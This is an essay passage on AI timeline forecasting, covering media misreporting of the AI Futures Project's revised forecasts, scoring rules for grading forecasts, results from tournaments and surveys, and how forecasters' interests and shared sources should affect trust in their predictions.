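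The team replied on 27 January with the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). It listed three mistakes in the coverage:

- Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.
- Several compared the old most likely year with the new model's output when every input was set to its median. These are different kinds of number, so the gap between them doesn't measure a change of mind.
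- Several attributed that output to Kokotajlo, although the dashboard opened with Lifland's inputs, as a note in the corner of the page explained.

The authors accepted some of the blame because they hadn't given much prominence to their old medians or their new most likely year. They also changed the dashboard to open with Kokotajlo's inputs.

Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years, and Lifland's moved about three and a half. Comparing 2027 with 2034 makes the change look like seven years. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had lengthened, and the Guardian's article mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess, but only after several paragraphs.

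### Shorter again

Ten months later the forecasts were shorter than they had been when *AI 2027* came out. The April 2026 figures for TED-AI below apply the team's reported shift of about a year and a half to the January dates:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | TED-AI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
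| November 2025 | TED-AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The last two rows have different milestones because the team changed which one it emphasised, so reading down a column would exaggerate how far the forecasts moved. For the same milestone, SAR, Kokotajlo's median moved from about the end of 2028 in August to some time in 2027 in November. The November update gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

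Over a longer period, the retreat looks small. The team's history puts Kokotajlo's median at about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. The 2070 figure is a guess based on a 30% chance by 2040, and other entries come from remarks about slightly different milestones, such as the automation of remote jobs. To keep a reliable record, a forecaster should write down the same few percentiles for the same milestone at every update.

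The November update's title had the same problem as the original one. Lifland and colleagues called the update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but in the text they wrote that SAR would "likely" arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially and deliberately slowed AI down. This time they, rather than a journalist, had left the probability and the condition out of the title. Mowshowitz worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility.

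The press coverage was also vague. The headline of Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) continued "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". "May" and "as soon as" fit a 5% chance as well as a 60% chance, so the headline is hard to fault but gives readers very little to plan with.

### Choosing which number to repeat

Some academic articles, like newspapers, report selectively. Of the seven academic articles that Adamczewski found quoting either date from the 2023 ESPAI, six gave only the earlier HLMI date and none gave only the later FAOL date. If each of those six had chosen a date by coin toss, the chance of all six choosing HLMI would have been 1 in 64.

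Seven articles is a small sample, and there are innocent explanations. More than twice as many researchers had answered the HLMI question, which gave an author with room for only one number some reason to choose the HLMI date. But three of the six articles that AI Impacts lists have catastrophic or existential risk in their titles, and an early date makes those subjects seem more pressing. Whatever the motive, a reader of only these articles would probably never learn that the same survey also produced a date 69 years later.

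People can also quote selectively from a single distribution. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of TED-AI before the next presidential term. Somebody arguing for urgent action can quote that figure, while somebody arguing for patience can quote the 72% chance that it would not happen by then. Ord suspects that a substantial part of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same curve.

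### What to publish

A forecaster can't control the headlines, but can make the right numbers easy to find and copy. A published forecast should contain:

- **The definition of the milestone.** Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI more precise before it could estimate the probability, which it put at about 6%.
- **The full distribution.** If there is only room for three numbers, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are a good choice. Anyone who also gives a most likely year should label it.
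- **The conditions.** Lifland and colleagues clarified only in August 2026 that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.
- **The evidence,** with guesses marked as guesses. It also helps to add predictions for the next year or so, which Redwood Research wished Anthropic had made, because readers can check them before the main date arrives.
- **The previous values,** for the same person, milestone and percentile.
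- **The reasons for any change.** New evidence, a corrected mistake and the passage of time can all move a median, and they should affect a reader's trust differently. Lifland's move from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, for instance, came partly from corrections to the team's model.

The Guardian's headline, "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", contains none of these. It doesn't even name the right event, because the new model gave no date for the destruction of humanity. With the figures available by early 2026, and the condition that the team later spelled out, the headline and first paragraph could have read:

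Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* project, now sees an even chance that AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by December 2030. Last April his date was 2028. He changed it partly because AI has advanced more slowly than in his scenario. He still gives a one in ten chance that such AI will arrive by some point in 2027, and a one in ten chance that it will arrive after 2050 or never. His forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

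## Scoring forecasts against what happened

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, so people can compare forecasters over many questions instead of judging them by famous hits and misses. The choice of rule matters most when something happens that a forecaster called very unlikely, as has often been the case in AI forecasting lately.

### Three scoring rules

The Brier score, which LEAP uses for yes-or-no questions, is

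(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast and *o* is the outcome, 1 for Yes or 0 for No. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. On one set of ForecastBench questions in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the median forecasts of superforecasters averaged 0.111 and those of the public averaged 0.145.

Good calibration alone doesn't guarantee a good Brier score. Suppose 50 out of 100 events happen. Someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Someone else gives 90% to 50 of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% to the rest, of which 5 happen. That person is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.09, because they can tell likely events from unlikely ones. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) instructed AI forecasters to aim for both qualities.

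The log score is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is the same penalty as the log loss Adamczewski recommends for fitting curves, and it has no upper limit. If an event happens, forecasts of 2% and 0.01% get similar Brier scores (0.96 and 1.00) but very different log scores (3.9 and 9.2). The log score is therefore better for rare disasters, where the difference between 1 in 50 and 1 in 10,000 matters a lot. But it is awkward for a large panel, because anyone who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinitely bad average.

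Numerical forecasts need a different rule. For quantities that grow by multiplication, such as revenue, a simple one is the number of doublings between the forecast and the outcome:

|log₂(outcome ÷ forecast)|

A forecast of $10 billion scores 1 if the outcome is $20 billion or $5 billion, because both differ from the forecast by a factor of two. For benchmark percentages, the difference in points is usually easier to interpret. Neither score measures how well the forecaster estimated their uncertainty. A rough test is to count how many outcomes fall between the forecaster's 25th and 75th percentiles, since about half should.

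### A solved problem and an unresolved question

In mid-2025, LEAP panellists forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. If that solution counts, the 10% forecast has a Brier score of (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81.

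| Forecast for the end of 2027 | Brier score if Yes | Log score if Yes | Brier score if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 10% (median LEAP expert) | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 |
| 7% (Todd) | 0.86 | 2.66 | 0.005 |
| 2% (Dan Mayland, superforecaster) | 0.96 | 3.91 | 0.0004 |

A single miss of this size can spoil a good record. If a forecaster who normally scores 0.11 gets 0.81 on one of twenty questions, their average rises by 0.035, which is as large as the gap between superforecasters and the public on ForecastBench.

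The official answer for 2027 may still be No, because it depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland, who also co-authored the LEAP report, explains that he looked up Clay's rules before forecasting. Before Clay considers a problem solved, a qualifying outlet must publish the solution, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Clay therefore could not recognize a solution from September 2026 until September 2028 at the earliest. Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) also reported that Clay would wait at least two years.

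In September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. Clay's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called this a moment of "enormous historic significance" and defended the "unhurried" evaluation process. LEAP's terms mention a report of a solution, not the award of the prize, so the question's organisers could perhaps accept a statement that Clay makes in 2027. Until they decide, the score of 0.81 is provisional and could change to 0.01.

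The question's rules also affect what the 10% meant. Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Marking him down for the 2% would penalise him for taking the rule into account. Murphy and colleagues found that many panellists with low forecasts had cited the same rule, while others doubted that AI could do the mathematics. The median therefore reflects both the rule and doubts about AI's mathematical ability. The best a grader can do now is publish two scores, one under the official terms and one for whether AI solved a problem.

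Other forecasts of the same achievement had different terms. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 38% chance of a yes on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). They had to forecast only whether AI would solve a problem before people did, not when. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, and the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

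The 2024 ESPAI had no such documentation. Its median date for solving a long-standing mathematics problem was about 2054. The Brier formula requires a probability rather than a date, but if the chance were the same every year, a median 29 years away would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026, for a Brier score of 0.92.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) covered threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. They could earn rewards for accuracy and for arguments that made other people more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

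The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four results in AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
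| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On the olympiad question, the two groups' Brier scores are close, at 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. Their log scores differ more, at 3.8 and 2.5, because the experts gave the result nearly four times as much probability.

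Experts did worse than superforecasters on the climate questions. In 2024, machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million, about 32 and 60 times the actual amount. The experts were also more optimistic about the price of green hydrogen, and again further off. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. They were closer to the truth on AI, where progress sped up. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

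The institute also compared the participants with two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants didn't beat either formula. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still didn't beat the trend line. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which makes a simple formula hard to beat. A low average score reported without such a comparison may just mean that the questions were easy.

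### A good record that didn't last

The 2016 ESPAI's forecasts looked excellent for several years. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded its 32 narrow milestones in 2023, using some subjective judgement about when AI had reached each one. Researchers' median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. Only one result, AI's failure to beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, fell outside their 90% range.

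Researchers answered the same questions in 2022. Nine milestones came earlier than their median forecasts, and the researchers had given eight of these less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some of those milestones had already been reached before the survey. ChatGPT reached five others about three months after it, although the median forecasts had put them four to ten years away.

Alexander suspects that respondents partly choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. If people always say that a moderately hard task is six years away, and AI first does it in 2022, their 2016 forecast will be right, but the same answer in 2022 will be wrong because AI can already do the task. A grader who had seen only the first survey would have trusted the second one far too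 much.

### Forecasts for 2025

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast how AI would do by the end of 2025. Most heard about it through social media or the site's newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were much more bullish than ESPAI's researchers. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the outcomes:

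| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
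| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and were not consistently too high or too low. The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is less impressive because OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported score of 24%, while the survey was open. That score was already higher than the median forecast from people who had answered before the announcement.

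Respondents underestimated revenue by 0.93 doublings. The survey's out-of-date starting figure explains only part of the error. Epoch estimates that revenue was $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and many respondents seemed to expect it to double or triple in a year. Tripling from $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Respondents overestimated public concern by 1.68 doublings, a larger error than for revenue. Some expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a leading political issue within the year. People who follow AI closely can easily overestimate how much others think about it.

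The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models, and the results show how much one resolution can change an average score. Respondents gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% to one for model autonomy. Both happened, and the average Brier score for the two questions was 0.14. Respondents gave a 30% chance to a higher rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In May 2025 the organisers expected to leave that question unscored, because OpenAI had replaced its rating system. Epoch's analysis records it as Yes, since GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition. Including that question raises the average to 0.26, slightly worse than the score for answering 50% every time.

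### Eighteen months of surprises

Todd compared forecasts by several groups with progress up to October 2026, and found that almost everyone had been too slow. The forecasts included Todd's own, made as a member of the LEAP panel:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | LEAP experts: 75% in 2030; Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
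| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panellists: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most panellists about both benchmarks. On FrontierMath, AI passed the median expert's forecast for 2030 four years early. The bullish respondents to AI Digest's survey had forecast the 2025 score almost exactly, so the error wasn't inevitable, although they were forecasting only a year ahead.

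Forecasters didn't underestimate everything. Todd and most of the others expected no large effects on employment or GDP by late 2026, and there haven't been any. They deserve some credit for this, but the XPT's no-change formula would have produced the same forecast. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies for the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported being somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025 and much too pessimistic about revenue. The revenue results don't fit the common view that AI does better on tests than in practice, and that forecasters should therefore expect high scores and modest usefulness. The employment result does fit it. Customers were evidently willing to pay for AI before it had any large effect on the number of jobs. A forecaster asked about AI's "impact" therefore needs separate forecasts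 for what it can do, what it earns, how many people use it and what happens to employment.

### How fast *AI 2027* is coming true

The AI Futures Project grades its scenario *AI 2027* by pace, because a scenario has no single probability to score. If a measure took ten months to reach a level that the scenario predicted after eight, progress on it ran at 80% of the scenario's speed. In August 2026 the project estimated that progress was running at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed, up from 65% in its first estimate for 2025.

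If that pace continues, an event that *AI 2027* placed two years after its publication in April 2025 will happen between about July 2027 and February 2028. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It was too cautious about revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

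The AI Futures Project chose the measures and graded its own scenario, and the result depends on some unreliable data. When it wrote the scenario, it overestimated how much AI was already speeding up programmers. It later decided that the speed-up in late 2025 was only about what it had originally assumed for early 2025, and it says this revision made the grade harsher. Because the starting estimate on that measure was too high, a low score for pace doesn't necessarily mean that AI improved slowly.

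The 70–90% pace also applies only to the easier part of the scenario, since the events up to late 2026 mostly extend trends that were already visible. The most disputed prediction, that AI will take over AI research and progress will then become much faster, is for a later date.

### Company leaders and 90% of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, which is correct if he meant all code written anywhere.

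But the verdict changes if Amodei meant code at companies like his own. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. On this reading, the forecast came true at most a year late. The percentage also depends on what counts as writing, because a programmer may heavily edit what an AI produces, and an AI can generate large amounts of code that people use once and delete. Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or what counts as writing it, so critics and defenders can each choose the interpretation that supports their view.

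The same problem affects other verdicts in the ledger. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training new ones. The ledger's verdict was based on employment. By that measure the forecast was a clear miss, since the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. But employment doesn't measure whether AI can read a scan better than a radiologist.

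A more favourable example is from January 2025, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and that people would see it in the next year or year and a half. OpenAI's solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, came about 20 months later. Hassabis was wrong about the company, but his timing for AI was only a couple of months out and far better than the experts' median. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute had said AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

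Todd concludes that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Someone who had expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. This rule works for Amodei's forecast only on the narrow reading, and it wouldn't make Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 correct. It is a reasonable correction for predictions about the next year or so, but nobody knows whether it works for longer-range ones.

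### Who picks the forecasts to grade

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its eleven predictions by September 2026, and only one of those five had come true. Todd found that AI forecasts mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Both results can be right, because they come from different kinds of forecast. The ledger collects "the loudest public predictions", and predictions of slow progress rarely make headlines. It therefore includes many predictions that could prove too optimistic, but omits cautious private ones, such as that of a researcher who expected a mathematical breakthrough in 2054.

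Grading every prediction in a series avoids this, but the grader still has choices to make. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits earn half a point. Neither percentage shows whether the forecasters were skilled, because the predictions had no probabilities. Getting half right would be impressive if each prediction had looked unlikely, but poor if each had looked nearly certain.

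Graders should fix the list of forecasts, the scoring rule and the treatment of ambiguous cases before they know the results, so that readers can trust the grades. AI Digest's survey nearly met this standard. Lifland entered the competition but stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he also made the resolution decisions and chose the scoring method.

### How much a track record shows

Even a carefully graded list usually contains less evidence than its length suggests. When AI improves quickly, scores on mathematics, programming and computer use tend to rise together, so a forecaster who is too slow on one will probably be too slow on the rest. If *n* questions have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

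*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent questions for estimating whether a forecaster leans too fast or too slow. With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, that is 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 1.2. Most of the striking misses in Todd's comparison come from one period of unusually fast progress. They are strong evidence that forecasters underestimated that period and much weaker evidence that they always underestimate AI.

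Accuracy over one year is also weak evidence about who is right about the distant future. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. The results therefore support both sets of dates, although the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarks that good benchmark forecasts from a group with a median of 2030 would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. One reason short-term accuracy is weak evidence, according to Epoch, is that forecasters can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil's timelines are long partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to whether AI can do real jobs, and FrontierMath scores can't settle whether he is right about that.

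In the XPT, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-range accuracy has therefore not yet shown whose long-range views to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would.

Scores are more useful for finding a specific mistake than for proving general skill. By the end of 2025, for example, Todd had stopped misreading growth curves and choosing midpoints between trends, and later forecasts were more accurate. A forecaster who records reasons along with numbers can correct such mistakes after a handful of questions, while proving general skill takes many more.

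The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, though only five domain experts answered. If Bostrom affirms it, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability, which would count heavily against the superforecasters. If he doesn't, the experts will have given 91% to what happened and the superforecasters 99%, a difference so small that it would barely help in choosing between their forecasts for 2050.

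## Checking a forecaster's interests and independence

Anyone who has to rely on an AGI forecast before its accuracy can be scored has to examine the forecaster and the evidence. It helps to ask what the forecaster gains from the answer, how many separate opinions support it, whether outsiders can inspect the evidence, and whether the forecaster's changes of mind were predictable.

### What the forecaster gains

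Company leaders have an interest in forecasting short timelines, which help them raise money, recruit staff and get the attention of governments. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's policy recommendations to the White House included its official forecast that AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's suspicion that some of the grandest claims about AI have "at least one eye on marketing".

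Campaigners, commentators and researchers can have interests too. A campaigner who wants regulation benefits from forecasting an early date, because that makes a new law seem urgent. A commentator known for scepticism benefits from a late date and would lose face by moving it earlier. A researcher may depend on a funder who pays for AI work because the funder expects AI to transform the world soon.

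A company may want its progress to look fast to investors but slow in a risk report. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference between the two versions doesn't prove that Anthropic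 understated the figure, since the public wording matched its central estimate.

A motive to make a forecast weakens it as evidence but doesn't make it false. Suppose a listener gives AGI within three years a 20% chance, and a company leader then predicts it. If the leader would predict it in 90% of cases where it was going to happen and 60% of cases where it wasn't, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5, and the listener's 20% becomes 27%. If someone with nothing to gain would predict it in 60% of the first cases and 15% of the second, the factor is 4, and 20% becomes 50%. A leader who would predict it regardless gives the listener no information, so the listener's estimate should stay at 20%, and lowering it to 10% because the speaker is biased would be a mistake.

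Ignoring people with a stake in the outcome can also mean missing better forecasts. In Todd's comparison, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while panellists with much less at stake expected progress to be slower than it was.

Some warnings go against the speaker's apparent interest. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down because AI was doing more and more of the work of creating its successors. A slowdown could cost Anthropic money. A critic could still say that talk of danger advertises the product, but if the critic can attribute any statement to self-interest, doing so doesn't help determine whether the statement is true.

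Hidden interests are worse than disclosed ones because nobody knows to check for them. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. OpenAI's access was a good reason to want a test on problems it had never seen, but it didn't prove that OpenAI had cheated.

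### How many opinions there are

Ten forecasters who agree provide much less evidence if they would all be wrong for the same reason. The formula that discounts a list of related benchmark questions also works for people. If *n* forecasters have errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. The formula comes from comparing variances. If each person's error has variance *s*², the average of *m* independent errors has variance *s*²/*m*. The average of *n* correlated errors has variance *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula. In simple cases, *r* is the share of the error variance that comes from causes the forecasters have in common.

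| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters count as | 100 forecasters count as | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Researchers can measure the correlation between forecasters' errors once questions have resolved. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three major language models, so asking all three is equivalent to getting about 1.2 independent opinions. The study found no sign that people on an elite forecasting platform had drifted towards the models' answers, but its test had only a 23% chance of detecting such a drift if there was one.

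Nobody can measure the correlation for AGI dates yet, so a reader has to look for shared sources. One was METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Five days later, in the AI Futures Project's update, all six authors forecast that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, and Lifland and colleagues named the METR report as the biggest influence. The safety researcher Paul Christiano gave three days of talks and an interview, and Mowshowitz collected these and other revisions in one post.

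If METR overestimated how much AI was contributing, many of the experts who appeared to agree were wrong for the same reason. With a correlation of 0.8, ten such revisions count as about 1.2 independent opinions. The 0.8 is a guess, and it would be lower if some experts had other reasons for revising, but even a correlation of 0.5 gives only 1.8.

Counting the same evidence repeatedly can produce false certainty. Suppose a reader gives SAR in 2027 a 20% chance, and thinks METR's findings are three times as likely if SAR is coming that year as if it isn't. The findings raise the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43%. If the reader then treats three forecasters' responses to those findings as three more equally strong findings, the odds reach 81:4, or 95%. The forecasters may understand METR's numbers better than the reader does, which justifies a small further change, but much less than the extra 52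 percentage points.

Sarma and colleagues make a milder version of this mistake. They call surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power "independent", so they treat their common shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal. Elsewhere they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. The warning is more convincing, since people who use different methods can still read the same METR graph.

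### Who listens to whom

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that people in the AI safety community were treating one another's timelines as independent when they all came from the same ten or so people. To test this, Clarke and McCaffary (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, asked users of two forums where people discuss AI risk whose views they relied on most. The 91 respondents could each give three answers. The two most common were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any of the rest.

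The next group was Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions.

Anyone could answer the survey, so its respondents aren't a representative sample even of the forums' users. It may also overstate how independently they think, because, as one commenter pointed out, it is "cool" to have a view of one's own. Another commenter, replying to Clarke's original post, said that people who hear technical reasons for a date often think they are judging the reasons when they are really trusting the speaker.

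The survey is four years old, but some of the people it names are still central to the discussion. Kokotajlo's team and Christiano produced the two reactions to METR's report that Mowshowitz called prominent, and Cotra now works at METR.

A comment on Clarke's post shows how one opinion can look like many. In 2018, more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI would soon pass a certain threshold, mostly because smart people they trusted had said so. The commenter asked a couple of them and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The dozen opinions were probably little more evidence than one, though AI did pass the threshold about a year later.

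Another comment cites laboratory experiments by Anderson and Holt on information cascades. In a cascade, people decide one after another and can see earlier choices. Once the first few agree, the next person can reasonably follow them even when their own private clue points the other way. Later choices then add no information, so if the first few are wrong, the whole group can be misled.

Sociologists have also studied the community. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, looked at its forums, careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human survival have merged into one community, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on this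 work to warn about heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and about everyone thinking alike.

This research describes how errors could become correlated but doesn't measure the correlation. Shared beliefs make people more likely to be wrong at the same time, but they don't make each person more likely to be wrong, since people may agree because they saw good evidence early. Epoch AI found that three-quarters of the respondents to AI Digest's survey thought high-level machine intelligence had more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes, which Epoch called a fairly common view in the AI safety community. The same respondents forecast the 2025 benchmarks well.

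Clarke recommends that people say whose views they have adopted and ask others how they reached theirs. Similarly, a reader comparing several forecasts can trace each one to its data and count the sources instead of the forecasters.

### Whether outsiders can inspect the evidence

A second opinion could not easily replace METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The agreement did let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

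They still have to decide whether to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too crude. An evaluator eager to please Anthropic would probably not have published that, but METR does need the company's permission to come back.

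Even honest and careful people make mistakes that others catch. Bouchard found the mislabelled percentages in LEAP, titotal found errors in the *AI 2027* model, and Adamczewski found badly fitting curves in ESPAI. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check the redacted evidence for similar problems, so it deserves less weight than public evidence that appears equally strong.

### Whether the revisions are predictable

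A forecaster who expects to be more confident next year should be more confident already. More precisely, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith derives limits from this rule. For example, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. If a forecaster at 10% saw a 60% chance of reaching 20%, the average would be at least 12%, so they should already be at 12% or higher.

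The rule concerns the average of the possible new forecasts, not the most likely direction of change. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 20% chance by the end of 2028 and expects new evidence to move that to either 60% or 10%. The average is 20% only if the chance of the rise is one in five. A fall is therefore four times as likely as a rise, but the forecaster has made no mistake, because the rise would be four times as large.

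For the same reason, several revisions in one direction don't prove that a forecaster is making an error. If each revision is equally likely to go up or down, five will all go the same way about 6% of the time. If each has an 80% chance of going down, all five will go down about 33% of the time. A reader who follows dozens of forecasters should expect to see some long runs.

A run of revisions in the same direction can still be a sign of underreaction, because people who move only part of the way towards new evidence have to keep moving. Mowshowitz accused forecasters of this in November, asking what they had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to say. The charge has some support, because Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 was already public and forecasters could have made part of the November revision in September.

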